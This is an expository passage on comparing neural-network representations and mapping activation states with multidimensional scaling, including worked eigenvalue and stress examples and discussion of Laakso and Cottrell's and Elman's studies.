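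Laakso and Cottrell accept that a state's content depends on its relations to other states, but they argue that states can still be compared across networks by using the distances between them and ignoring the axes. They give two networks the same m inputs, compute the m(m − 1)/2 Euclidean distances between the hidden patterns in each, and correlate the two lists. The correlation is 1 if the two lists have an exact increasing linear relation, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The networks may have different numbers of units, since each contributes one distance per pair of inputs. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling either set of points doesn't change the correlation.

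A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, is more lenient. In the eight-unit example, the Euclidean and cosine distances correlate at 0.995, and their ranks agree perfectly. Laakso and Cottrell's longer 2000 article made the method well known, but later accounts differ on which type of correlation it uses. Townsend describes an ordinary correlation, while Shea describes a comparison of ranks.

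### The colour networks

In their 1998 paper, Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample had measurements of how much light it reflected at different wavelengths. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples in four ways. The "real" encoding used 12 measurements as decimals, the "binary" one wrote the same measurements as 96 ones and zeros, and the "gaussian" one spread each measurement over several units as a bump. The "sequential" encoding gave the network only the three digits of the sample's number in the list, which still carried some information about colour because the list was in colour order.

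Five networks with three hidden units were trained on each encoding. The 627 samples gave 196,251 pairwise distances per network. These distances correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding but different starting weights, and above 0.8 between networks trained on the real, binary and gaussian encodings. In a second experiment, which varied the number of hidden units, networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Among networks with three to ten, the average correlation between those that shared an encoding was 0.934. Distances in the hidden layers correlated with the input distances at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the hidden layers were not simply copying the input.

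This answers the narrow form of the objection, since layers of three and ten units can be compared and turn out to be similar. The evidence about different senses is weaker. The real and gaussian inputs already correlated with each other at almost 1, and the binary inputs with both at about 0.6, so three of the four groups of networks received similar inputs from the start. Only the sequential encoding was very different, and its networks matched the others less well. In the second experiment, the correlation between real and sequential networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought a shorter training time was the most likely cause. Even so, both groups had learned to sort the same samples into the same five colours, so networks that learn the same task don't necessarily arrange their activation patterns in the same way.

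### The rejoinder

According to Shea, Fodor and Lepore (1999) argued in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that adding a unit to a layer adds a dimension of meaning, so a space with axes for "wet" and "drinkable" can't contain the same contents as one that also has an axis for "H₂O". If so, states in layers of different sizes never share a content, and a test that lets them match must be measuring something other than content. They also argued that similarity of content makes no sense unless two contents can also be identical.

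Shea replies that the first argument works only if each unit stands for a property. He assigns content to clusters of points instead, and a layer with three units can sort the same samples into the same clusters as a layer with ten. Identity is possible in principle, though rare in practice, because two networks with the same design, starting weights and training would correlate at exactly 1.

I find Shea's reply to the first argument convincing, but it gives up a good deal of what Churchland wanted. On Shea's theory, the distances between clusters are not part of what the clusters mean, so nearness between clusters no longer amounts to similarity of meaning. Two networks can have clusters with the same contents arranged quite differently, and they would then score badly on Laakso and Cottrell's test. A low score therefore proves little, though a high score is good evidence of shared content.

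Francisco Calvo Garzón raised a more practical objection in 2003, that the test needs both networks to receive the same inputs, whereas people learn the same concept from different examples. Townsend avoids this problem by comparing only the prototypes, the average pattern for each category, which two networks can share even if they saw none of the same samples. He tried this on networks trained to recognise people in photographs, using one set of ten people and another of fifteen.

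Networks with 80 hidden units were similar to each other on both measures. For the two sets, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.88 over all photographs, and 0.81 and 0.82 between prototypes. Networks with 5 to 25 hidden units still had correlations of 0.83 and 0.74 over all photographs, but only 0.07 between prototypes in both sets, so they had almost nothing in common beyond grouping photographs of the same person together.

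The overall correlation is high because any network that does this task has to put photographs of one person close together. The smaller set has eight photographs of each person, so only 280 of its 3,160 pairs show the same person. If those distances are short in both networks and all the others are long, the two lists of distances correlate strongly, regardless of which people lie near each other. Anyone claiming that two networks arrange their categories alike should therefore compare the prototypes as well.

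### Comparing brains with models

Neuroscientists faced a practical version of Fodor and Lepore's problem, because nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which neuron. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced the method of that name, which correlates distance matrices much as Laakso and Cottrell did. The matrices can come from brain scans, models or people's judgements of similarity.

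Researchers can tell which colour a person is seeing from activity in either V1, an early visual area of the brain, or V4, a later one. But the distances between activity patterns match the similarities people see between colours only in V4. In *Quality space computations for consciousness*, Fleming and Shea take this as a sign that V4, and not V1, is part of the basis of conscious colour experience. Their inference assumes that experienced similarity follows neural distance, which is close to Churchland's original idea.

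Correlating two dissimilarity matrices compares them pair by pair. Brown and Farivar argue in *The topology of representational geometry* that this kind of comparison can't capture the shape of a space, such as whether the points form a ring. In *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) extend the method with measures that combine distances with information about which states are neighbours.

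Distance matrices can be misleadingly similar when states are recorded over time. In the eight-unit example, the distance between two moments depends only on the lag between them. Any other network whose state drifts steadily will produce a matrix that correlates strongly with this one, even if it is doing something entirely different. A fairer test compares only pairs with the same lag, to see whether the two networks take their long and short steps at the same moments. This test can't be used on the example network, because all four of its steps are equally long.

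## Scaling the distances down to three dimensions

Matching all ten distances between the five moments in the eight-unit example requires four dimensions, so a three-dimensional map will make some distances too short or too long. Versions of multidimensional scaling differ in where they put these errors and in whether they use the sizes of the distances or only their order.

### Classical scaling

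Torgerson's method, which statisticians now call classical scaling, first converts distances into inner products (the sums written x · y earlier). If we measure every pattern from the average of all the patterns, the squared distance between two of them is

$$\|x_i-x_j\|^2=\|x_i\|^2+\|x_j\|^2-2\,x_i\cdot x_j.$$

The distance matrix gives only the left-hand side. But in a table of squared distances, the first term on the right is the same all along row i, and the second is the same all down column j. Subtracting each row's average and each column's average, then adding back the overall average, removes both terms. Multiplying what remains by −½ gives the inner products. This is double-centring, and in matrix form it reads

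$$B=-\tfrac12\,J D^{(2)} J,\qquad J=I-\tfrac1T\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where D⁽²⁾ is the table of squared distances, T is the number of moments and **1** is a column of T ones.

In the example, the squared distances from moment 1 are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, with an average of 4. The overall average of the table is 3.2. The entry for moment 1 with itself is therefore −½(0 − 4 − 4 + 3.2) = 2.4, and the entry for moments 1 and 5 is −½(8 − 4 − 4 + 3.2) = −1.6. The whole table B is:

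| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Moment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moment 1** | 2.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| **Moment 2** | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| **Moment 3** | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 |
| **Moment 4** | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| **Moment 5** | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Each diagonal entry is a moment's squared distance from the average pattern. Moment 3 has the smallest, so it is the most central. A negative entry means that the two moments lie in broadly opposite directions from the average.

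The program next finds the eigenvectors of B. An eigenvector is a list u of five numbers that B only stretches or shrinks, so Bu = λu, where λ is its eigenvalue. The program scales each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplies it by √λ, which gives one coordinate for each moment. It sorts these columns from largest eigenvalue to smallest and keeps the first three.

The eigenvalues in the example are 5.24, 1.45, 0.76, 0.55 and 0. They add up to 8, which matches the formula in *The Classical Multidimensional Scaling Revisited* (Mardia and Riley, 2021), where the total is the sum of the squared distances over all pairs (here 40) divided by the number of points. The first three eigenvalues make up 93 per cent of the total.

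| Moment | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.85 | −0.24 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.76 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.85 | −0.24 | 0.53 |
| 5 | −1.38 | 0.62 | −0.32 |

The first coordinate puts the moments in time order. The second is high at both ends and low in the middle, so the points form an arch (upside down with the signs used here), even though the block of active units moved in only one direction. Steady drift tends to produce this shape, which is one of the method's artefacts.

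| Lag | Original distance | On the three-dimensional map | On the two-dimensional map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.31 or 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.97 or 2.00 | 1.95 or 1.70 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 2.39 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.75 |

On the three-dimensional map, the network seems to slow down in the middle. The first and last steps are 1.31 long and the two between them are 1.13, though all four should be 1.41. On the two-dimensional map the steps are equal but much too short. The 93 per cent figure doesn't reflect these errors because it is a share of the squared distances, to which long distances contribute most. Successive states are usually close together, so the steps of a trajectory are among the distances that classical scaling can distort most relative to their length.

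### Why Euclidean distances give the PCA picture

Principal component analysis (PCA) works from the state table itself. It finds the direction in activation space along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The data-science course by SOCR, a statistics resource at the University of Michigan, also derives PCA as a search for the flat subspace closest to the points, and proves that both approaches give the same answer.

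Let X be the centred state table, with one row per moment. The entries of XXᵀ are the inner products of the rows, so if the distances are Euclidean, B = XXᵀ. PCA uses the eigenvectors of XᵀX, which has one row and column per unit. Take an eigenvector u of B with a positive eigenvalue λ, and let v = Xᵀu/√λ. Then

$$X^\top X v=\frac{X^\top (XX^\top u)}{\sqrt\lambda}=\lambda v,\qquad Xv=\frac{XX^\top u}{\sqrt\lambda}=\sqrt\lambda\,u.$$

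The first equation shows that v is one of PCA's directions. The second shows that projecting the points onto v gives exactly the coordinates that classical scaling produces.

Classical scaling of Euclidean distances gives the same plot as PCA of the same states, so the two plots don't count as separate evidence. The choice between them is practical. Elman's stream of 27,000 words gives a distance matrix with 729 million entries, while the covariance matrix for his 150 hidden units has only 22,500. PCA also shows how much each unit contributes to each axis, which can't be recovered from distances alone.

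The two pictures can differ with other distances. In the example, the cosine distance is a quarter of the lag, as for five equally spaced points on a line. Classical scaling of these distances therefore gives a straight line, with a single non-zero eigenvalue of 0.625. Taking the square root of each cosine distance before scaling brings the arch back, because the square roots are proportional to the Euclidean distances. To interpret a curve in a published map, a reader therefore needs to know which distances went into the program.

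### Negative eigenvalues

The eigenvalue of an axis is the sum of the squared coordinates along it, so a negative eigenvalue means that no arrangement of points, in any number of dimensions, has exactly the given distances.

Lara Kassab's thesis, *Multidimensional Scaling: Infinite Metric Measure Spaces* (2019), gives an example with four points. Three of them are all 2 apart, and the fourth is 1 away from each of them. The fourth point would have to lie at the midpoint of all three sides of a triangle at once, which is impossible. The steps above give eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0 and −0.25. Classical scaling drops the negative one and places the fourth point in the centre of the triangle, 1.15 from each corner rather than 1.

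Cosine distance can cause the same problem. For three patterns at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, the cosine distance is 0.29 between neighbouring patterns and 1 between the first and last, which is more than the two smaller distances combined. The eigenvalues are 0.50 and −0.11, besides the zero that double-centring always produces. Taking the square roots of the distances first also avoids this problem.

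Mardia and Riley show what happens to individual distances, using travel times between five railway stations in Yorkshire. Their eigenvalues are 3,210, 1,439, 61, 0 and −964. If δ is the original dissimilarity, d the distance on a map with p dimensions, and uᵢₗ moment i's entry (here, station i's) in eigenvector l, then

$$\delta_{ij}^2-d_{ij}^2=\sum_{l>p}\lambda_l\,(u_{il}-u_{jl})^2.$$

Leaving out a positive eigenvalue makes distances too short, and leaving out a negative one makes them too long. On the two-dimensional map, Headingley and Horsforth are 7.1 apart instead of 11, mainly because the map leaves out the eigenvalue 61. Leeds and York are 45.5 apart instead of 31, almost entirely because it leaves out the eigenvalue −964.

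Percentages like the 93 per cent above are ambiguous in such cases. The two dimensions of the railway map account for 124 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues, 99 per cent of the sum of the positive ones, or 82 per cent of the sum of their absolute values. The 99 per cent figure shows almost none of the misfit, so anyone who reports a percentage should say which sum it is based on.

Adding dimensions may not help either. Sonthalia, Van Buskirk and colleagues (2021), in *How can classical multidimensional scaling go wrong?*, prove that when many eigenvalues are negative, the error in the squared distances first falls and then rises as the number of dimensions grows. The railway example suggests why, since all five eigenvalues add up to 3,746 but the first two alone add up to 4,649. The squared distances on the map are therefore too large in total, and a third dimension can only make them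 larger. Tsang and Pereira (2014), in *Taking all positive eigenvectors is suboptimal in classical multidimensional scaling*, show that discarding an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue can reduce the error.

### Eighty patterns with nothing in common

The opposite extreme is the hypothetical layer in *Multidimensional scaling and the space of mind*, in which each of eighty units has its own job. There are eighty patterns in which exactly one unit is on. Any two differ at two units, so every distance is √2, or 1.41. Double-centring gives B = J, which has 79 eigenvalues of 1 and a single 0. Three dimensions therefore keep 3/79 of the eigenvalue total, or 3.8 per cent. The typical (root-mean-square) distance on the map is 0.28.

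A program will still produce a plot. Mardia and Riley prove that the first eigenvalue is positive for any table of dissimilarities, so there is always at least one dimension to draw. With 79 equal eigenvalues, the data don't determine which three directions come first, so the choice depends on details of the software.

One valid choice produces eight clusters. A researcher can divide the eighty patterns into eight groups of ten in any way and place each group at one corner of a cube with sides of 0.22. The three coordinates satisfy every condition for eigenvectors of B, and this map keeps the same 3.8 per cent as any other classical solution. Patterns in the same group lie on top of one another, although their original distance is 1.41. Another valid choice moves six patterns away from the centre and leaves the other 74 together there. *Multidimensional scaling and the space of mind* calls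 any grouping here "completely arbitrary", and a researcher can tell this from the eigenvalues before looking at the picture.

### Fitting the distances themselves

Classical scaling doesn't minimise errors in distance. It minimises strain, the sum of squared differences between the inner products in B and those on the map. Metric scaling in the narrower sense minimises errors in the distances. The usual measure of these is Kruskal's stress,

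$$\text{stress}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}(\hat d_{ij}-d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}},$$

where dᵢⱼ is the distance on the map and d̂ᵢⱼ is the target. In the simplest version the target is the original distance multiplied by a constant, which the program chooses to give the best fit. Setting the constant to 1, the three-dimensional classical map of the five moments has a stress of 0.07. Its distances are on the whole too short, and enlarging the map by 4 per cent lowers the stress to 0.06.

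A map's size has no meaning, so a fair measure of fit shouldn't depend on it. Kruskal's stress doesn't depend on size if the program chooses the constant. *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) points out that the widely used "normalized stress" does, because it compares the map's distances with the originals without rescaling them. It equals 1 for a map shrunk to a single point, falls to a minimum as the map grows, and then rises without limit. In *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized*, Smelser, Miller and Kobourov (2024) used it to compare three maps of one dataset, one of them random. When they enlarged the maps by a factor of more than 9, the random map had the lowest normalized stress. Comparisons of methods by this measure are unreliable unless the researcher first scales each map to the size that minimizes its normalized stress.

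No formula gives the arrangement with the least stress, so programs improve an arrangement in steps. The standard method is SMACOF ("scaling by majorizing a complicated function"), which Jan de Leeuw introduced in 1977. At each step, the program constructs a simpler, bowl-shaped function that equals the stress at the current arrangement and is nowhere below the stress. It then moves the points to the arrangement at the bottom of the bowl. The stress there is no higher than the bottom of the bowl, which is no higher than the stress at the previous arrangement, so the stress can't rise. *Finsler Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) presents the same argument as three conditions: the bowl must touch the stress function, bound it from above, and be easy to minimise.

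If all pairs count equally, each iteration moves a point A to the average of its current position and one position set by each other point. That position lies on the line from the other point through A, at the correct distance from the other point. Doing this once for all five moments simultaneously, starting from the classical map, lengthens the short steps from 1.13 to 1.22 and lowers the stress from 0.071 to 0.052. Part of the drop in stress comes from the enlargement alone.

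The researcher can also give pairs different weights. A weight of zero leaves out a missing distance. Extra weight on pairs of successive moments would make the steps of a trajectory more accurate but longer distances less accurate.

### Keeping only the order

Nonmetric scaling allows the targets d̂ᵢⱼ to be any numbers that increase with the original dissimilarities. The program alternates between fitting the best rising step function of targets to the distances in the current map and moving the points to bring their distances closer to those targets. As *Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (2019) explains, the map then reflects only the order of the dissimilarities, while metric scaling also uses their differences and ratios.

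If the five moments are equally spaced on a straight line, their distances are in the right order, because a longer lag always means a longer distance. Nonmetric scaling can therefore reach a stress of zero in one dimension. The arch also has zero stress if the program allows equal dissimilarities to become unequal distances, and a program that starts from the classical map will then stop where it started. Since the line and the arch fit the ranks equally well, a researcher who gets one has no grounds for rejecting the other. The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance no longer matters, because both put the pairs in the same order.

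Allowing more freedom in how the dissimilarities are transformed also lowers the stress without making the map more accurate. Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw (2022), in *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, scaled the correlations between eight items of an intelligence test in four ways. Stress was 0.227 when the target distances had to be proportional to the dissimilarities, 0.080 when the program could also add a constant, 0.070 when the targets could follow a smooth rising curve, and 0.015 when they only had to preserve the order of the dissimilarities. Stress values are comparable only between maps that use the same type of transformation.

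Nonmetric scaling, which uses only the order of the distances, is the natural choice for people's ratings, as Shepard saw. It is less obviously right for activation patterns, where a distance of 2 is twice a distance of 1. It makes most sense there when the researcher distrusts the measure's numerical scale, for instance because noise has lengthened all the distances by a similar amount.

### Local minima and the number of moments

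A method that only ever lowers the stress can stop at a local minimum, where every small movement of the points raises the stress but a quite different arrangement would fit better. Classical scaling with clearly separated eigenvalues doesn't have this problem, and SMACOF programs often start from its solution, which is sensible but not always best. When Mair and colleagues mapped similarity ratings of twelve countries, the classical start led to a stress of 0.2185, and the best of 100 random starts led to 0.2178.

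A difference that small gives little reason to prefer either map, though the two may still look different. Mair and colleagues recommend comparing the solutions from many starts, after rotating and reflecting them to remove meaningless differences. They would then pick the solution that is easiest to interpret among those with acceptable stress. That advice suits a psychologist with a theory to test, but when nobody yet understands the hidden layer, choosing the most readable map risks selecting the pattern the researcher hoped to find. It is safer to report only the features that the good solutions share.

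The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of moments. A hundred moments have 4,950 pairs, a thousand have 499,500, and Elman's 27,000 words have about 364 million. Each majorisation step goes through every pair. The time needed for a full eigenvector calculation grows with the cube of the number of moments, but the program does it only once. Sonthalia and colleagues note that stress-type methods are slow by comparison, which is why many people settle for classical scaling. For long recordings, researchers can thin out the moments, average them, or use PCA if the distances are Euclidean.

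### How many dimensions, and how good a fit

*Multidimensional scaling and the space of mind* describes the choice of how many dimensions to use as a trade-off between accuracy and ease of viewing, which the researcher settles by taste. People can view at most three dimensions, but the states may need more. A scree plot shows either the eigenvalues in descending order or the stress for one, two, three and more dimensions, and the usual advice is to stop where the curve bends and levels off. The curve for the eigenvalues 5.24, 1.45, 0.76 and 0.55 bends after the first value, but the curve for the 79 equal eigenvalues has no bend.

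Real curves are often smooth, and readers disagree about where they bend. SOCR prefers comparisons with data that have no structure. Under the "broken stick" rule, an eigenvalue counts only if its share of the total is larger than the share expected if the total were broken into pieces at random. With four pieces, the expected shares of the largest two are 52 and 27 per cent. For the five moments, the first two eigenvalues have shares of 65 and 18 per cent, so only the first dimension passes. In Lloyd's case, the first share is 1.3 per cent, below the 6.3 per cent expected by chance, and no dimension passes.

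Parallel analysis compares the table's eigenvalues with those obtained after shuffling the values within each column many times. SOCR applied several rules to six measurements from 33 people with Parkinson's disease. Parallel analysis kept one component. The common rule of keeping every eigenvalue above 1 kept two, as did a test of how well the components predicted held-out values, by a margin of 0.0001. Another drawback is that shuffling the moments of a recording destroys the continuity of the states along with all other structure, so even an aimless drift would pass the test.

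A Shepard diagram shows where the map fits badly. It has one dot for each pair, with the original dissimilarity on the horizontal axis and the distance on the map on the vertical axis. In the diagram for the five moments in three dimensions, the pairs at lags 2, 3 and 4 lie on or near the diagonal, while the four single steps lie below it. Stress combines the errors into one number, so it can't show that they are concentrated in the single steps.

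Correlation is a poor measure of how well the two sets of distances match, because it can be perfect even when the shapes differ. *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling* (Borg, 2020) gives the example of three points with distances of 1, 2 and 3, which lie on a line, and three with distances of 2, 3 and 4, which form a triangle. These distances correlate perfectly. The same objection applies to Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of networks. Borg recommends the congruence coefficient, which is calculated like a correlation but without subtracting the averages.

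Kruskal did offer verbal grades for stress: 0.20 was poor, 0.10 fair, 0.05 good, 0.025 excellent and 0 perfect. People still apply them, but the stress to expect depends heavily on the number of points. Borg lists the average stress for completely random dissimilarities in two dimensions:

| Points | Order only | Constant and multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.138 |
| 10 | 0.190 | 0.236 |
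| 20 | 0.298 | 0.318 |
| 50 | 0.370 | 0.376 |
| 100 | 0.396 | 0.398 |

A nonmetric map of six points with no structure would have a stress close to "good", and the five-moment example has even fewer points. Borg quotes a rule of thumb from Kruskal and Wish that a map needs more than four points per dimension, so a three-dimensional map needs at least thirteen. The example's stress of 0.07 is therefore not evidence of structure, although it is calculated correctly.

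The grades can also be too harsh. Borg placed points at random in a square, added random errors to the distances between them, scaled these noisy distances and compared the map with the original positions. With twenty points, and errors that varied about as much as the distances, the average stress was 0.182, which is nearly "poor". But after alignment, the map's coordinates correlated at 0.921 with the true ones, compared with an average of 0.305 for unrelated arrangements. Beyond about ten points, adding more raised the stress but generally improved the recovery, because more distances then constrain each point and their errors partly cancel.

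Requiring stress to be lower than it is for random data is a better test than a grade, but a weak one. Mair, Borg and Rusch (2016) point out in *Goodness-of-Fit Assessment in Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding* that nearly all real data have some structure and will pass. They prefer permutation tests, which rearrange the actual data. For distances calculated from a table, they shuffle the values of each variable separately, recompute the distances and scale them again. A map of seventeen symptoms reported by earthquake survivors had a stress of 0.184, and fewer than one in a thousand shuffled datasets fitted as well. A map of nine ratings of managers had a stress of 0.241, and 29 per cent of shuffled datasets fitted at least as well. Mair and colleagues recommend using several such checks together, including leaving out one point at a time to see whether the rest of the map stays in place.

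### t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE

Many plots of activation patterns use newer methods that sacrifice accuracy over long distances to show neighbourhoods better. t-SNE turns distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, and arranges the map to reproduce those probabilities. It keeps close neighbours together, but the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them mean little. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting graph. It is usually faster than t-SNE and has much the same limits, and its overall layout can depend on the starting positions. PHATE models random walks on a similar graph, compares points by where the walks are likely to lead, and applies metric scaling to the result. This brings out gradual change and branching, which is why researchers have adapted it to training runs. But its distances are no longer distances between activation patterns,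 and the smoothing can make noisy states look like a continuous path. Classical or metric scaling is safer for measuring how far apart an early state and a late one are, as long as the fit is good.

### Reading the map

A map shows which states are close, which are far apart, and which lie between others, all within the errors of the fit. The axes are arbitrary, and a stress-based program may return the same map rotated, reflected or shifted. Classical scaling fixes its axes in order of variation, but the first axis is only the direction in which the recorded states differed most. Recording a few more moments could rotate that axis, and axes with nearly equal eigenvalues can swap order.

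A three-dimensional map is also flattened when shown on a screen, so points can overlap because one is behind the other. *Multidimensional scaling and the space of mind* therefore includes two views of its map of 36 brain-imaging experiments. The tasks that involved hearing look like a tight cluster from one end, but the side view shows them spread along a line from verbal to non-verbal tasks.

Handedness is just as arbitrary. If u is an eigenvector, so is −u, and SOCR notes that the sign a program returns can depend on the algorithm and even the computer. The arch in the example opens upwards, but would open downwards with the opposite signs. Reversing one axis also turns a clockwise path into an anticlockwise one, so two maps whose paths circle in opposite directions may show the same sequence of states.

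## Adding time: one map of all moments, or one map for each

Multidimensional scaling takes no account of the order of the moments. If a researcher shuffles the rows of a state table, the rows and columns of the distance matrix change places too, but every moment keeps its distances to all the others. Let P be the matrix that does the shuffling and B the table of inner products from classical scaling. If Bu = λu, then

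$$(PBP^\top)(Pu)=PBu=\lambda\,(Pu).$$

The eigenvalues stay the same, and each eigenvector has the same coordinates in a new order, so every moment keeps its position on the map, apart from possible sign flips.

The five moments of the eight-unit example therefore form the same arch whether the network passed through them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The two orders look different only when the researcher draws a line connecting the moments in sequence. The first path has four steps of 1.41, for a total of 5.66. The second is 8.45 long and doubles back across the arch.

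A line from point to point shows the order of the states but not the time between them, since two consecutive points may be a millisecond or an hour apart. Shading the points from light to dark can show elapsed time, though a long path becomes hard to follow. Using time as one axis shows both order and duration, but leaves one fewer dimension for showing the distances between states. A recurrent network goes from one state to the next without passing through intermediate states, so a smooth curve through the points adds bends that are not in the data.

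### Reading the path

In *Time Curves*, Bach, Shi and colleagues drew such lines through maps of Wikipedia revisions, video frames, weather maps and brain scans, and catalogued the recurring shapes. Five shapes matter most for a network's states, and the full distance matrix provides a check on each.

| Shape | On the map | In the distance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The path comes back to an earlier point | The distance between the two moments is no larger than a typical single step |
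| Loop | The path repeats a circuit | Distances are small whenever the lag equals the length of the circuit |
| Fork | Two runs start together and separate | The distance between the runs at the same moment is near zero, then rises |
| Jump | One segment is much longer than the rest | That single step is much larger than the others |
| Settling | The segments shorten and the points bunch together | Single steps shrink, and the late moments are all close to one another |

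Apparent returns to an earlier state most need checking against the original distances. A classical map of Euclidean distances is a projection, which can shorten distances but never lengthen them. States that are far apart on the map are therefore far apart in the original space, but states that coincide on the map may differ in the dimensions left out. A map that minimises stress can either shorten or lengthen distances.

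For the same reason, it is easy to read too much into crossings. Bach and colleagues mapped average rainfall across the United States through the year. The curve closes into a ring, as a yearly cycle should, but it also crosses itself, and they conclude that the pattern around October and November was the same as in March and April. However, paths cross easily in two dimensions, and many crossings would disappear if the map had a third. The conclusion could be checked against the original distances between those dates.

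Sometimes a researcher can rule out a return to an earlier state without looking at the matrix. If one of Elman's networks receives the same input at every step, its present state determines its next one. Two points that coincide on the map but lead to different next points must therefore represent different states. A path that seems to double back must also differ from its earlier course in some dimension that the map omits.

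The matrix doesn't help when the distance measure itself is flawed. Bach and colleagues also mapped world temperatures from 1884 to 2012, and the later part of the path appeared to head back towards the nineteenth century. Their program had compared pictures of the globe in greyscale, so it counted the dark blue of cold years and the dark red of warm years as similar, a mistake they could see by looking at the pictures.

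A recurrent network usually returns only approximately to an earlier state. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, trained networks on an artificial grammar in which each letter moves the string from one node to another, and each node allows only certain next letters. A network with three hidden units accepted every grammatical string in their tests and rejected all the others. Its activation patterns fell into clusters that matched the nodes, but the openings T, TS and TSS left it in slightly different states even though they all lead to the same node. With 15 hidden units, the patterns mostly did not match the nodes, although the network could still recognise the strings perfectly. A map may therefore show no returns even when the network behaves as if it had returned to an earlier state.

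Jumps and bunching can also come from how the data were recorded. Bach and colleagues point out that widely spaced points may mean either that the process sped up or that sampling was less frequent.

### Distance against lag

One plot can test several of these readings at once. For each lag k, the researcher averages the distances between all moments that are k steps apart:

$$\bar d(k)=\frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{t=1}^{T-k} d(x_t,x_{t+k}).$$

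Simple kinds of movement give recognisable curves. In this table, the distance at lag 1 is always 1.

| Movement | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 | Lag 6 | Lag 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight drift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Every step at right angles to all earlier ones | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2 | 2.45 | 2.83 |
| Circle of eight steps | 1 | 1.85 | 2.41 | 2.61 | 1.85 | 0 |
| Alternation between two states | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

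The eight-unit example follows the second row, multiplied by 1.41. Each step switches one unit off and another on, and no other step involves those two units, so every step is at right angles to the rest. A random walk in many dimensions gives nearly the same curve, so a steady rise is not evidence of an orderly sequence. If the states fluctuate around a fixed average, the curve levels off, and the lag where it levels off shows roughly how long the network's activity stays similar to its past.

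Averaging over all pairs at the same lag can hide a single event. If a network recorded at a hundred moments returns at moment 70 to its state at moment 10, that return is only one of forty pairs at lag 60, and it barely changes the average. Plotting a dot for every pair avoids this, because the return appears as one low dot among high ones. The longest lags have few pairs, and the very longest has only one.

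The matrix also shows more accurately than the map how direct a path was. Bach and colleagues compare the straight-line distance between two points with the length of the curve joining them. In the eight-unit example, the first and last moments are 2.83 apart and the path between them is 5.66 long, a ratio of 0.50. On the two-dimensional map, the distance is 2.75 and the path length is 4.00, a ratio of 0.69. The path looks straighter on the map because the map shortens single steps more than long distances.

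### Elman's sentences

In his 1990 study, Elman grouped hidden patterns by hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by joining the most similar patterns first and then joining the resulting groups. The tree of average patterns for his 29 words separated verbs from nouns and divided the nouns into animate and inanimate. When he clustered the individual patterns instead, every occurrence of "boy" stayed on the branch for "boy". Within that branch, most occurrences at the start of a sentence were grouped apart from those at the end. Such a tree shows which states are alike but, as Elman noted, not how they are related in time.

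Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in sentences such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". Here "feed" has to agree with "boys", even though "Mary" is closer. The network failed when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start. It succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and raised the share containing relative clauses to a quarter, a half and finally three quarters. He then ran the training sentences through the finished network, calculated the principal components of its hidden patterns, and traced the paths of individual sentences along these components word by word. Some of the sentences he traced were simple ones from the training data, while those with relative clauses were new to the network.

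The second component encoded whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman plotted it against word position for "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys". The two paths separated slightly at the first word and came together again after the verb, when the subject's number no longer mattered. With "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the gap lasted through "who boys chase" and closed at the main verb. The network kept the subject's number for as long as it was needed, which a tree of similarities would not have shown.

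The depth of embedding appeared in components 1 and 11. The sentence "boy chases boy" traced a simple shape, from the subject at the lower left, up to the verb, and across to the object. A relative clause traced the same shape, shifted left and slightly down, and closer to the noun it described. A clause inside that clause was shifted further. After about three levels the copies became unreliable, which was most harmful when one clause interrupted another and the network still had to match a verb to its subject. On a coarser map, these shifted copies could easily be mistaken for a loop.

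A three-dimensional classical map of the same patterns would show components 1 to 3. It would include the difference in number but omit component 11, which contains much of the evidence about depth. So a feature can be important to the network's task while contributing little to the distances.

Choosing components by their appearance is also risky because seventy components make 2,415 pairs, and anyone who looks through enough of them will find some attractive pictures by chance. Elman's best defence is that the displaced copies appeared in all sentences of the same grammatical form. An even stronger defence would be to choose the pair of components on one set of sentences and measure the displacement on another.

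### One large matrix or many small ones

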